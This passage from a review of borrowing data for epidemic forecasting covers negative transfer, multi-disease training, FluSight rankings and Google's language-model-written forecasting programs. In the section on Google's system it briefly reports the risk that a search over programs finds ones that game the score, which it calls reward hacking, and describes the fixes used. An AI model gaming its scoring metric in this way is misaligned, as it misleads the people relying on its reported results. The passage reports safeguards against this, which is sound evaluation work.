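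Adding equations to a neural network is not enough to beat a good pretrained model, at least for dengue. In tests by Shukla and colleagues with 78 weeks of data, a network trained with the dengue equation as a constraint had errors of 48.1 in Malaysia and 68.9 in Mexico, compared with 23.8 and 54.9 for the pretrained model TiRex. The constraint did make training more reliable. In Mexico, it reduced the standard deviation of the error across random seeds from 14.2 to 0.4.

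### Retraining a wastewater model with local data

A study of US wastewater shows how much local data can add to a borrowed model, although it used neither a mechanistic model nor a small correction. In *Wastewater-based epidemiology predicts COVID-19-induced weekly new hospital admissions*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on data from 99 counties, including the concentration of virus in wastewater, vaccination, weather and measures of social vulnerability. They retrained it every four weeks and used it to forecast admissions in 60 other counties.

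Without data from the new counties, the average error there was 7 to 8 patients per 100,000 people. When Li and colleagues included those counties in the regular retraining, the error fell to 4 to 5 for forecasts up to three weeks ahead and to 6 for the fourth week. This test was also retrospective. It left out values that the authorities had hidden because they represented fewer than four patients, so it provides little evidence about counties with very few admissions.

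A small correction might have achieved part of the gain from retraining. In the original 99 counties, a version without retraining had an MAE of 3.3 to 3.8 patients per 100,000, depending on the week, and its errors averaged 1.7 to 3.8 in one direction. Much of the error was therefore a steady bias, which a single offset can reduce. Li and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in the 60 new counties required retraining the whole model.

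### Can two numbers repair a bad base model?

Critics can object that a scale and an offset are useless when the base model gets the shape or timing of an outbreak wrong. Suppose cases run 50, 100, 200, 100, 50 over five weeks, but the base model predicts 50, 50, 50, 100, 200, with the peak two weeks late. The best-fitting scale for that forecast is −0.44, which would turn every predicted rise into a fall. No choice of scale and offset moves the peak to the right week. Xie and colleagues write that output corrections in general can remove systematic errors but "cannot recover signals that the backbone has never represented".

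TREA-Net can do somewhat better than this, because the dengue model adds information about climate and the residual can differ from week to week. But γ can only enlarge, shrink or reverse a correction learned in Colombia and Nicaragua. The results also support the critics. The correction helped PatchTST most in Mexico with 78 weeks of data, where it lowered the error by 16.8 percent, but the corrected error was still 36 percent higher than that of uncorrected TiRex. Only one of the 16 corrected forecasts from locally trained base models (four models, two countries and two record lengths) beat uncorrected TiRex, by about 1 percent.

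Changing more parameters does not always make up for a poor base model either. When Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned TimeLLM on regional flu data, the squared error of its one-week-ahead forecasts fell from 10.43 to 0.34. That was still more than twice the error of zero-shot Chronos, even though the fine-tuning data covered many years.

A department should therefore choose a good base model before it tries to correct one. The 20 validation weeks in the dengue study would probably be enough to choose TiRex over PatchTST in Malaysia, where TiRex had about half the error. They may be too few to detect a 5 percent improvement from a correction, especially if dengue is quiet during those weeks and an outbreak follows.

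## When do borrowed data help, and when do they harm?

Every method that borrows data reduces chance error in the local estimate but adds some bias from the source. Borrowing does harm, which is called negative transfer, when the added bias outweighs the reduction in chance error.

### How far off can the source be?

Suppose a department wants to estimate an average from *n* independent local observations with standard deviation *s*. The local mean has an expected squared error of *s*²/*n*. A large source gives a precise estimate that is off by *d*, so its squared error is *d*². The source is the better guide when

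|*d*| < *s*/√*n*

When *s* = 3, the source can be off by up to 2.12 with two local observations, but by only 0.67 with twenty. If the source estimate also has chance error, its variance must be added to *d*².

The department can also mix the two estimates. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derive the best weights, which are the shrinkage weights of partial pooling with *d*² in place of *t*². They show that the best mix is worth at most *s*²/*d*² extra local observations. For *s* = 3 and *d* = 1, that is nine:

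| Local observations | Largest gap at which the source wins | Squared error, local mean | Squared error, source | Squared error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.12 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 104 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Nine extra observations add a lot to a record of two but little to a record of 104 independent observations. But weekly counts are correlated, and at the week-to-week correlation of 0.9 used earlier, 104 weeks carry only about as much information as 5.5 independent ones, so the tolerable gap rises from 0.29 to 1.28.

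The threshold also depends on the model the department would otherwise fit. In the regression example given earlier, *p* coefficients add *p*σ²/*n* to the squared error. With 104 independent weeks, a local model with 52 coefficients predicts less accurately than borrowed coefficients whose predictions are typically off by less than 0.71σ. For a local model with four coefficients, the threshold is 0.20σ. Borrowing therefore looks better when the local model has too many coefficients for its data.

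Borrowed data clearly helped in *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025), which covers respiratory syncytial virus in US states. A model trained on seven states and fine-tuned on one year of local data consistently beat models trained only on one, two or three years of local data.

Borrowing more data from a biased source cannot remove the bias. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, a model trained only on 1,240 simulated flu seasons did worse than one trained only on 20 real seasons.

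### What general error bounds add

Source and target data can differ in more than their averages. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) prove a more general result for classifiers, such as a model that predicts whether admissions will rise next week. Leaving aside sampling error, a classifier's error on the target is at most the sum of its error on the source, a measure of how much the inputs differ between source and target, and the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve on both.

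The inputs differ greatly if an algorithm can easily distinguish source examples from target examples, perhaps because one series is mostly zeros. The outcomes that follow those inputs can also differ. If five weeks of slow growth usually precede a surge in the source and a decline in the target, no single model can predict both well, even if the inputs look similar.

That last quantity is the hardest to estimate because it requires target outcomes. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that similar terms appear throughout the field and that estimating this one usually requires labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target data to estimate it accurately would not need to borrow any. They treat it as negligible in their experiments on product reviews, where words of praise mean much the same for books and kitchenware, but epidemic forecasters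 can't assume the same.

The difference in inputs is easier to measure because it requires no outcomes, but the guarantee is still useless for a short record. For a linear classifier with nine weekly counts as inputs and 100 windows from each series, the bound adds about 4.2 for sampling error alone, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound also assumes independent examples, and overlapping windows are far from independent.

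The theory is more useful for showing when to stop borrowing. In an illustration with 1,600 word features and a fixed difference between source and target, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, adding even unlimited source data would make the error bound worse.

### Sixty-six diseases and four training sets

The Los Alamos study by Beesley and colleagues is the broadest test of how much dissimilar data a disease forecaster can usefully add. They forecast 20 data streams, with up to 2,926 local series between 2010 and 2024, one to four weeks ahead. For each stream, they trained the same models on four increasingly broad data sets: the stream alone, all streams for the same disease, all diseases with the same transmission route, and all 66 diseases.

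Beesley and colleagues used three types of model. Boosted trees used features calculated from each series, such as its recent trend and whether it seemed to be near a peak. An LSTM took up to 52 weeks as input and forecast one week at a time. The method of analogues compared the last five weeks with a library of past five-week stretches, selected up to 4,422 of the closest, and forecast the median of what had followed them. They retrained the trees and the LSTM once a year and updated the library every week.

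This produced 21.4 million forecasts. Training on the single stream gave the lowest MAE in only 15.1 percent of cases, where a case is one local series forecast by one type of model. The broader sets beat the single stream in most direct comparisons:

| Training data | Beat the single stream, all models | Beat the single stream, without analogues |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease | 61% | 66% |
| Same transmission route | 78% | 84% |
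| All diseases | 72% | 81% |

The LSTM gained the most and the method of analogues the least. If each type of model contributed about the same number of cases, broader data would have helped the method of analogues in roughly half of cases for two of the three sets and in two-thirds for the other.

Borrowed data tended to help most when the stream had little history. For US flu hospital admissions, the short series in the health department's problem, all three models improved markedly with other flu data and improved again with data on other respiratory diseases. Forecasts for two other flu streams, which already had a lot of data, improved comparatively little. Borrowed data also tended to help more with series that were easier to forecast, possibly because erratic series contain few patterns that any training data could help a model learn.

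The analogues also show which diseases a model draws on when it has no disease labels. For COVID-19, 75 percent of the stretches it picked came from respiratory diseases, which made up 63 percent of the library. Flu supplied the most overall, but relative to the amount available, the method more often picked scarlet fever, which few epidemiologists would have ranked first as a source for COVID-19. In forecasts of national US cases, the method drew heavily on flu throughout the pandemic, while the share from earlier COVID-19 data grew.

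### How strong is the headline result?

Beesley and colleagues report that other data streams improved the forecasts in 84.9 percent of cases. This figure is the share of cases in which the single stream did not come first. Four equally good training sets would each come first 25 percent of the time by chance, so borrowing would appear to help in 75 percent of cases even if it did nothing.

The chance figure may be even higher. For COVID-19 and dengue, nearly all the data on each disease came from one source, so the single-stream and same-disease sets were almost the same. If they were practically identical for half of all series, and the two versions split their wins evenly, the single stream would come first about 21 percent of the time by chance. The overlap may also explain why same-disease training won only 61 percent of its comparisons, since it had little data to add for many series.

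A forecaster also has to choose a training set before seeing the outcomes, whereas the 84.9 percent figure counts a success for borrowing whenever any of three alternatives turns out best. The direct comparisons avoid this problem, since chance would give 50 percent in each. The 78 percent for training on data from the same transmission route is therefore still good evidence for borrowing, although borrowing did not improve the forecasts in about a fifth of cases.

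COVID-19 supplied more than half of the series, and these mostly rose and fell in the same few waves. If, for example, its share were 55 percent and same-route training won in 90 percent of those cases, the overall success rate of 78 percent would imply a rate of only 63 percent for all other diseases. In the separate results for diseases other than COVID-19 and dengue, the trees and the LSTM improved somewhat, but the analogues did not clearly improve when other diseases were added.

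The lower success rate of the all-disease set is also hard to interpret. Beesley and colleagues used only half of its training rows to keep it manageable, so although it covered more diseases than the same-route set, it lacked some of that set's rows, probably including some of the most relevant examples. Its weaker results could come from irrelevant diseases, the missing rows, or both.

Finally, these comparisons run the same model with different data, so they do not show whether it beats a persistence baseline or a smaller local model. An LSTM is too large to train on a short stream alone, so using one as the local model makes borrowing look good.

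### Why did the dengue forecasts get worse?

Dengue was the clearest case of negative transfer. When Beesley and colleagues added data on other mosquito- and tick-borne diseases, the LSTM and analogue forecasts became markedly worse and the tree-based forecasts slightly worse, so a shared transmission route was evidently a poor guide to which data would help.

They suggest that a mismatch in noise was the cause. They measured noise by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the previous ten weeks divided by their average, and it differed greatly between the dengue data and the wider set. Dividing each series by its latest value hides this difference because it removes the size of the original counts. A model trained mostly on noisier series could learn to predict that rises will soon reverse, and then miss the start of a real dengue outbreak.

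The trees had the coefficient of variation as an input, which could explain why they were harmed less. But they also rescaled with a smoothed value and filtered outliers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that input. Retraining the trees without it, or the LSTM with it, would be a better test.

When the training data included all 66 diseases, the trees and the analogues did about as well on dengue as they did with dengue data alone, and the LSTM did better. The mismatched series could still be included, but they made up a smaller share of the data. The harm may therefore depend on how much one unsuitable group dominates the training data. If so, adding more varied data could remedy it.

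Variety in the training data can also do harm. *DELPHYNE* (2025), which presents a pretrained model for financial and other time series, reports an experiment with two kinds of artificial series, one imitating volatile markets and the other built from wavelets. A model trained on both made significantly worse zero-shot forecasts than models trained on only one. A model trained on a mixture has to infer which kind of series it is forecasting from the recent history, and a short history provides little evidence.

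### Choosing sources that look similar

Beesley and colleagues advise forecasters to compare a source's noise, predictability and seasonality with the target's before adding it. They recommend caution when these differ greatly, unless the model can account for the difference or the target has extremely little data. The second exception follows from the threshold, since a larger difference is tolerable when *n* is small.

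Correlation is another obvious way to screen sources. Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, tested it on daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus. They divided other countries by whether their rank correlation with Cyprus during the training period was at least 0.3 in size. These are the MAEs for forecasts up to a week ahead, over a test period that included the end of the largest wave:

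| Training data | Boosted trees | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus only | 461 | 487 |
| Correlated countries | 352 | 408 |
| Uncorrelated countries | 423 | 372 |
| All countries | 361 | 370 |

Both models needed foreign data to beat the persistence baseline, which had an error of 445. Screening countries by correlation did not consistently improve on using all of them. The transformer had a lower error with the uncorrelated countries than with the correlated ones, but its results varied so much between training runs that this difference means little. Komodromos and colleagues point out that correlation compares countries on the same date. A country whose waves have the same shape as those in Cyprus but arrive a month later can therefore be a good source of examples despite a low correlation.

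Borrowing from all countries also lowered the error in two other test periods. The boosted trees' gain in the first period came entirely from the waves, when their error fell by 26 percent, but in quiet weeks it rose by 7 percent. Averaging the error over a whole period can therefore hide harm in one phase of an epidemic and benefit in another.

Geography is no more dependable as a guide to which data to borrow. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial forecasting methods, found that most methods that used adjacency data did worse than baselines that forecast each series separately. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) found that averaging growth rates across US hospital regions linked by distance, commuting or mobility tended to make outbreak detection worse. Places that exchange many travellers can still differ in immunity,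 climate or how they respond to an outbreak.

### Weighting sources instead of excluding them

A forecaster can keep every data source and limit its influence. *Cross-Learning from Scarce Data via Multi-Task Constrained Optimization* (2025) fits a compartmental model to 15 countries at once and caps how far each country's parameters may differ from shared values. For Argentina's COVID-19 peak, fitting the model to that country alone gave errors of 108 days in timing and 2,474 percent in height. Forcing all countries to share the same parameters reduced these errors to 8 days and 76 percent. With the cap, the model predicted the correct day and had a height error of 0.07 percent.

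Such precision on one peak must be partly luck. The separate fit was also a weak baseline, because it had a recovery rate of zero. A prior on the infectious period would have ruled that out without data from any other country.

In *When to Transfer*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025) add source data to a linear model in small batches. Before adding each batch, they estimate how much it will reduce the target error, subtract a margin for uncertainty, and stop if the result is no longer positive. In their simulations, the method never did worse than using the target data alone. On two real data sets, its gains were limited, and its main benefit was preventing large losses.

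The formal guarantee, which limits the risk of accepting a harmful batch to 5 percent, requires a margin of about 4.4 standard deviations. The researchers found such tests overly conservative and used a margin of 0.01 standard deviations in all experiments, so the guarantee does not apply to the method that produced the good results.

*Improving time series estimation and prediction via transfer learning* (2025) proves that its method can match the error rate of target-only learning when the sources are useless. But the rate describes only how fast the error shrinks as the record grows, and constant factors can still affect the error a great deal at 104 weeks.

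*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) proves that, in general, no method can reliably get the full benefit of many sources from the data alone, although a method could if it were also given a ranking of the sources by relevance. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) extends this result to sources with any amount of data each. The proof requires the number of sources to grow exponentially with the data per source, so it does not rule out choosing sensibly among ten well-recorded diseases. The result supports the paper's advice to use outside knowledge, such as which sources are less contaminated or closer to the target.

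### Can a small target series support the screening?

For noise, the answer is mostly yes. Ten weeks averaging four cases each are enough to estimate the minimum chance variation at about 50 percent of the average, give or take four percentage points. A forecaster can give the model this information by adding the original count level as an input, as suggested earlier for pooled models.

Predictability is harder to measure. Beesley and colleagues use sample entropy, which depends on how often two stretches of a series that match for a few points also match at the next point. If 60 pairs of stretches match for two weeks and 40 of those pairs also match in the third week, the sample entropy is −ln(40/60), or about 0.41, and if none match in the third week, it is infinite.

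Researchers who use the measure on brain scans and heartbeats disagree about how much data it needs. *A Strategy to Reduce Bias of Entropy Estimates in Resting-State fMRI Signals* cites findings that the measure is unreliable below 100 points when it compares two-point stretches, and that results for 200 points or fewer are extremely sensitive to the settings. In *Aging and cardiovascular complexity*, 80 heartbeat intervals were enough to tell young adults from old ones, but shorter records gave infinite values. A two-year weekly record has about 104 points, which is close to these minimums. A series of mostly zeros can also look highly predictable only because the zeros match each other.

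The gap *d* is the hardest quantity to judge. If the source is precise, the standard error of the department's estimate of *d* is *s*/√*n*, the same as the threshold that *d* must not exceed. If the true gap is twice the threshold, using the source would quadruple the squared error, yet a significance test at the 5 percent level would miss the gap almost half the time. Using the source whenever the test is not significant would then give an average squared error about 2.4 times that of the local mean.

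In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 100 local and 1,000 source observations, this kind of test had a higher worst-case error than every method that chose a weight from the data. For a single average, no rule based on the data can beat the local mean at every possible gap. But Chen and colleagues prove that with at least five regression coefficients and enough data to estimate the noise, a data-based weighting has lower total expected error than local data alone, however biased the source is. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed errors, and the gain becomes very small when the bias is large. Even so, the result favours adjusting a source's weight over simply deciding whether to include it.

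The method of Cherkaoui and colleagues needs about 50 target observations for validation. That is nearly half of a two-year record, so the department would be judging the sources on roughly one flu season.

The department can get more evidence by testing its borrowing rule on other states with long records. It could cut each record to two years, apply the rule, and score the forecasts on the years it held back. This would show how often the rule helps in similar states and how badly it fails when it doesn't help. It would not show whether the rule would fail in the department's own state.

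## Do the gains survive real-time forecasting?

Most of the gains reported so far come from retrospective tests, in which researchers run a method on past data and compare its forecasts with known outcomes. In a real-time test such as FluSight, teams submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and cannot change them later. Retrospective tests are quicker and cheaper, but they tend to make a method look better than it would have performed in real time.

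### Counts that changed later

Suppose hospitals first report 80 admissions for the latest week and later correct the figure to 100. The next week, they admit 110 patients. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest reported value, would have been 80 in real time and missed by 30. If it were made a year later from the corrected record, it would be 100 and miss by 10.

This problem affected a prominent result from Google. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) presents a system, now called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), that uses a language model to write forecasting programs. In a retrospective test on COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, its average weighted interval score (WIS) was 25.9, which is 11 percent below the 29.1 of the CDC's ensemble. But ERA used the corrected counts, while the teams behind the ensemble had only the provisional ones.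 Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count later changed:

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA's lead was largest where revisions changed the count most, and it had no lead where they hardly changed the count. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week produced a fifth of the total lead. Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains virtually all of ERA's lead. This may be a slight overstatement, because ERA still led by 6 percent where the latest count changed by 10 percent or less, though revisions to earlier weeks could explain some of that 6 percent too.

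The distortion is greatest when only one of the methods being compared used corrected data. If researchers run the same model with and without borrowed data, both versions use the same corrected counts, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score. That difference could still change in real time, because an error in the latest count worsens forecasts more when a model follows that count closely.

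Real-time forecasters can add a nowcasting step, which estimates what the latest incomplete counts will eventually become. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (2026) reports that these estimates generally worked well, although some models overestimated early January counts because of the Christmas break. The latest counts can have large gaps. In one weekly edition of CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts*, 31 states each had fewer than 80 percent of their hospitals reporting for the latest week.

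### Choices made after the outcome

Researchers who test on past data can also try many versions of a method and report the ones that worked. In one part of the ERA study, 14 strategies beat the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble. Each strategy made 624 forecasts across 52 jurisdictions and four horizons, but on only three dates. ERA checked each program on an earlier block of weeks before using it, which guards against some overfitting, but three dates are still too few to tell which strategies were better and which were lucky.

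Real-time submission prevents this kind of selection, but teams often change their models along the way. Meyer and colleagues had less than two weeks to prepare for the 2022–23 season and relied mainly on ARIMA and a vector autoregression. They replaced the autoregression with boosted trees for 2023–24, so their two FluSight results come from different systems. In a season summary, Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists three changes to its flu model between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025. A FluSight rank therefore measures a team's work over a winter, including its adjustments, more than it measures a fixed method.

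### How much can one season show?

A FluSight season produces thousands of forecasts but much less independent evidence. Suppose models A and B each forecast 50 states every week for 25 weeks, giving 1,250 comparisons, and A's true average score is 5 percent better than B's. Suppose also that the difference in a single comparison has a standard deviation of 40 percent of the average score. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 1.1 percent, and A would almost certainly score better over the season.

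But flu often changes direction in many states at once, and a model that misses the change misses it in most of them. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5 between states and 0.5 between neighbouring weeks, then by the formulas given earlier, 50 states count as about two independent states and 25 weeks as about eight independent weeks. The 1,250 comparisons are then equivalent to about 16 independent ones. The standard error rises to 9.9 percent, and the worse model finishes ahead in about 31 percent of seasons.

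Luck matters even more when many models compete. Suppose A faces 38 rivals, each as good as B, and each model's seasonal score has an independent chance error of 7 percent, which matches the standard error above. A would come first in only about one season in ten. If all 39 models were equally good, the winner would still look about 15 percent better than average. These figures depend on the assumed correlations and don't account for the possibility that next winter may suit different models.

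### FluSight from 2022 to 2026

The winners have changed every year. Meyer and colleagues list the CDC's top five models for the first two seasons in the table below, and Delphi gives scores from a public dashboard for the third. That season's leader, PSI-PROF, came from the company Predictive Science, which describes its flu model as a compartmental model whose transmission rate changes over time, fitted to produce a separate forecast for each state.

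| Season | Leading model | Approach | CDC's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | MOBS-GLEAM | Mechanistic simulation | Fifth |
| 2023–24 | *Flusion* | Joint training on three flu records | Second |
| 2024–25 | PSI-PROF | Compartmental model | WIS 9% higher than the leader's |
| 2025–26 | Google's ensemble | Programs written with a language model | Seventh of 39 |

Which model ranks first also depends on the score. In 2024–25, PSI-PROF had the best weighted interval score (WIS) on the dashboard, but CEPH-Rtrend had the best mean absolute error.

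Meyer and colleagues' system, which added reconstructed past seasons to the short admissions record, ranked fourth of 20 teams in 2022–23 and second in 2023–24. If all the teams were equally good, a given team would have only a 2 percent chance of matching or beating both ranks. The approach was therefore probably better than the typical entry, though the ranks do not measure the size of its advantage.

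More models now beat the persistence baseline than when the admissions forecasts began. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that only six of 23 models did so in the first season, but 12 of 18 did in the second. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) applies a stricter standard, which requires a model to beat the baseline consistently in all 50 states, Washington DC and the nation as a whole. In 2025–26, 12 of 39 models met it. The evaluation excluded another 14 models, mostly or entirely because they had submitted too few forecasts.

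### Google's machine-written models

*Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced that Google's entry came first in the 2025–26 evaluation. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. A language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs it, scores its forecasts, and uses the scores to decide which programs to modify next. The search branches like a tree, so the system can return to an earlier program if a series of changes stops improving the forecasts. The final forecast combines several of the resulting programs, which use quite different methods.

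A search that tries so many programs can find some that score better without forecasting better, a problem called reward hacking. Martinson and colleagues found in retrospective experiments that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented it. They also used an automated judge to check that each program implemented the epidemiological theory it was supposed to follow.

This result is much stronger than the earlier retrospective one because Google submitted the forecasts in real time. Google Research (2026) says that the system made forecasts for every state up to four weeks ahead and also entered the CDC's COVID-19 and RSV projects. Bracher and Funk, who had rejected the earlier claim, call its real-time performance convincing and report that it led for all three diseases. Leading for three diseases is less likely to be luck than leading for one, although all three results come from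 the same winter.

The evidence is more independent for flu than for COVID-19 and RSV, because the CDC carried out the final flu evaluation itself. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, consults on Google's project and co-authored the paper by Martinson and colleagues. RSV had no public leaderboard in April 2026, so Google relied on its own analysis.

### Forecasts fail when flu turns suddenly

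Even the best systems had trouble when flu activity changed quickly. In the 2025–26 season, national hospital admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. CDC reports that the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals did not capture the increase in late December or the decrease in mid-January. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that coverage was lowest at that season's peak, on December 30, 2023.

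German forecasters had a similar problem in 2024–25. Most of their models beat simple benchmarks, but many predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too early. Some forecasts of hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections put the peak in late January, but it came in mid-February. *SpatialEpiBench*, which tested models on past data from 11 forecasting tasks, also found that the models often underpredicted outbreaks or missed them entirely.

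Borrowed data should help models forecast peaks, because a short local record contains few of them, but the results so far do not show that it has solved the problem. A model can score well on average by forecasting accurately in the many weeks when flu changes slowly. Near a turning point, the model has to infer from a few provisional counts whether the trend has changed, and data from earlier winters cannot confirm that.

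### How much of the success comes from borrowed data?

*Flusion* and the system of Meyer and colleagues provide the best real-time evidence for borrowing, because both relied on older flu data and finished near the top of the FluSight rankings. But FluSight ranks whole systems, so a high place could also come from better intervals or more experienced modellers. The tests that removed *Flusion*'s borrowed data were run after the season, so they are not real-time evidence.

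The 2024–25 results are less favourable to borrowing. Delphi used the same two older flu records as *Flusion* in part of its final model, yet its average WIS of 139.7 was close to the CDC ensemble's 140.8 and about 9 percent worse than PSI-PROF's 128.6. Delphi changed its model during the season, so these scores don't directly compare borrowed data with a compartmental model. Still, a mechanistic model with state-specific fits could outperform one that borrowed data once a few years of admissions data were available.

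Delphi also found that a short but timely local signal could help. Adding emergency department visits improved its model more than adding data on symptom searches or virus levels in wastewater.

Google's first place is weak evidence about the effect of borrowing alone, because the system could change both the data and the form of the model. The earlier ERA study provides some evidence about borrowing. In that study, the system rebuilt eight models from the COVID-19 hub, and six of them beat the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the originals had used. The test was retrospective, so corrected counts may have helped with the six successes, but they would not explain the two failures.

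RSV is closer to the health department's problem because its admissions record is much shorter than flu's. Martinson and colleagues report that their system handled this "cold start" in real time, and that its forecasts for all three diseases consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles. This is encouraging for forecasting with little data, though we cannot tell from one winter whether the advantage will last.

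A simple, direct test would be for a team to submit forecasts every week from two versions of the same model, one with borrowed data and one without, and keep both versions unchanged for several winters.

### The first weeks of an outbreak

FluSight covers a familiar disease that returns every year. For new outbreaks, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) built *IDOBE*, a retrospective benchmark of 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases. They cut long records into single waves lasting 8 to 52 weeks and forecast each wave one to four weeks ahead as it unfolded.

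The benchmark happens to compare local fitting with pooled training. Adiga and colleagues fitted two statistical models to each outbreak separately, using only the weeks seen so far. They trained nine neural networks on 60 percent of the outbreaks, or about 6,500, and tested them on others. The table shows the average percentage error for the better statistical model, exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks the most weight, and for two of the networks:

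| Weeks ahead | Exponential smoothing, one outbreak | Temporal Fusion Transformer, pooled | Simple neural network, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 69% | 59% | 68% |
| 3 | 83% | 66% | 68% |
| 4 | 100% | 73% | 68% |

Pooled training helped most at longer horizons. Before an outbreak's peak, however, exponential smoothing scored slightly better than the pooled networks on a version of the WIS, although it learned only from the current outbreak. The networks did better after the peak. Pooling therefore helped least during the rise, when hospitals most need a warning.

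This result is more striking because Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to training and testing at random. A network could train on a COVID-19 wave in Ohio and then be tested on the same wave in Michigan, an advantage no forecaster would have in real time. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the borrowed data, because the networks also differ from exponential smoothing in design. The benchmark also has no persistence baseline.

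The benchmark also doesn't test the hardest cases, where data are scarcest. Every model needs at least eight weeks of data before its first forecast, and Adiga and colleagues left out US county data because the counts were too sparse and noisy.

### Small places, new targets and poorer countries

The FluSight results provide little evidence about places smaller than a state. Twelve models beat the baseline everywhere in 2025–26, including in the least populous states, but most counties have far fewer admissions than any state. In *SpatialEpiBench*, sparse data and outliers substantially reduced accuracy.

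Teams also forecast the share of emergency department visits due to flu, a newer target with a shorter record. The CDC had not yet published its evaluation of these forecasts when it released its evaluation of the 2025–26 admissions forecasts in September 2026.

The real-time programmes in the United States and Germany run in wealthy countries with regular electronic reporting. A low-income country may have longer delays, fewer laboratory tests and no archive of earlier versions of its data, so good results from FluSight are weak evidence that forecasts would do as well there.

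### Would a better score change a decision?

A health official could object that a lower WIS matters little unless it changes a decision. Suppose staffing an extra ward for a week costs $100,000, and not having one during a surge costs $400,000. The hospital should open the ward if the chance of a surge is above 25 percent. If a better model lowers the estimated chance from 10 to 5 percent, its score may improve, but the ward stays closed. The decision would change if the model instead raised the estimate from 20 to 30 percent.

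Average scores can hide this difference, especially on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of 50 for an outcome of 40 counts about as much as a forecast of 50,000 for an outcome of 40,000. Google Research reports its leaderboard rankings on this scale. The scale gives small states a fair weight, but it also gives quiet weeks almost as much weight as weeks when hospitals fill up.

One team's improvement may also have little effect on what decision-makers see, because the CDC bases its public messages on the ensemble. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) already lists Google's model among the contributors, but one better forecast among several dozen barely moves the ensemble's median.

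Health agencies use forecasts. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports running two models every week from May to October 2025 for a national programme that assessed the winter's respiratory diseases. The CDC issues a seasonal outlook to help officials prepare, for example by indicating when hospital demand might peak, according to its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. This is evidence that officials want forecasts, but it does not show that a score 10 percent lower would have changed their plans. The models also predict the timing of peak demand poorly, and that timing matters for those plans.

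Some newer tools focus on predicting the timing of outbreaks. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes a system that uses transfer learning and Google searches to signal the start and peak of outbreaks in all 50 states. In early October 2026, the CDC launched a forecasting website with more local detail than its earlier tools. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the CDC says the site identifies state peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches, and community peaks up to one and a half weeks earlier.

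Two extra weeks could be enough to rearrange staff or postpone operations, so they could help a hospital more than a modest gain in WIS. But the announcement gives no rate of false alarms and does not name the earlier approaches. "Identifying" a peak could also mean recognising sooner that it has passed, which helps a hospital decide when to close a ward but not when to open one. The gain is smaller for communities, as one would expect from noisier local counts.
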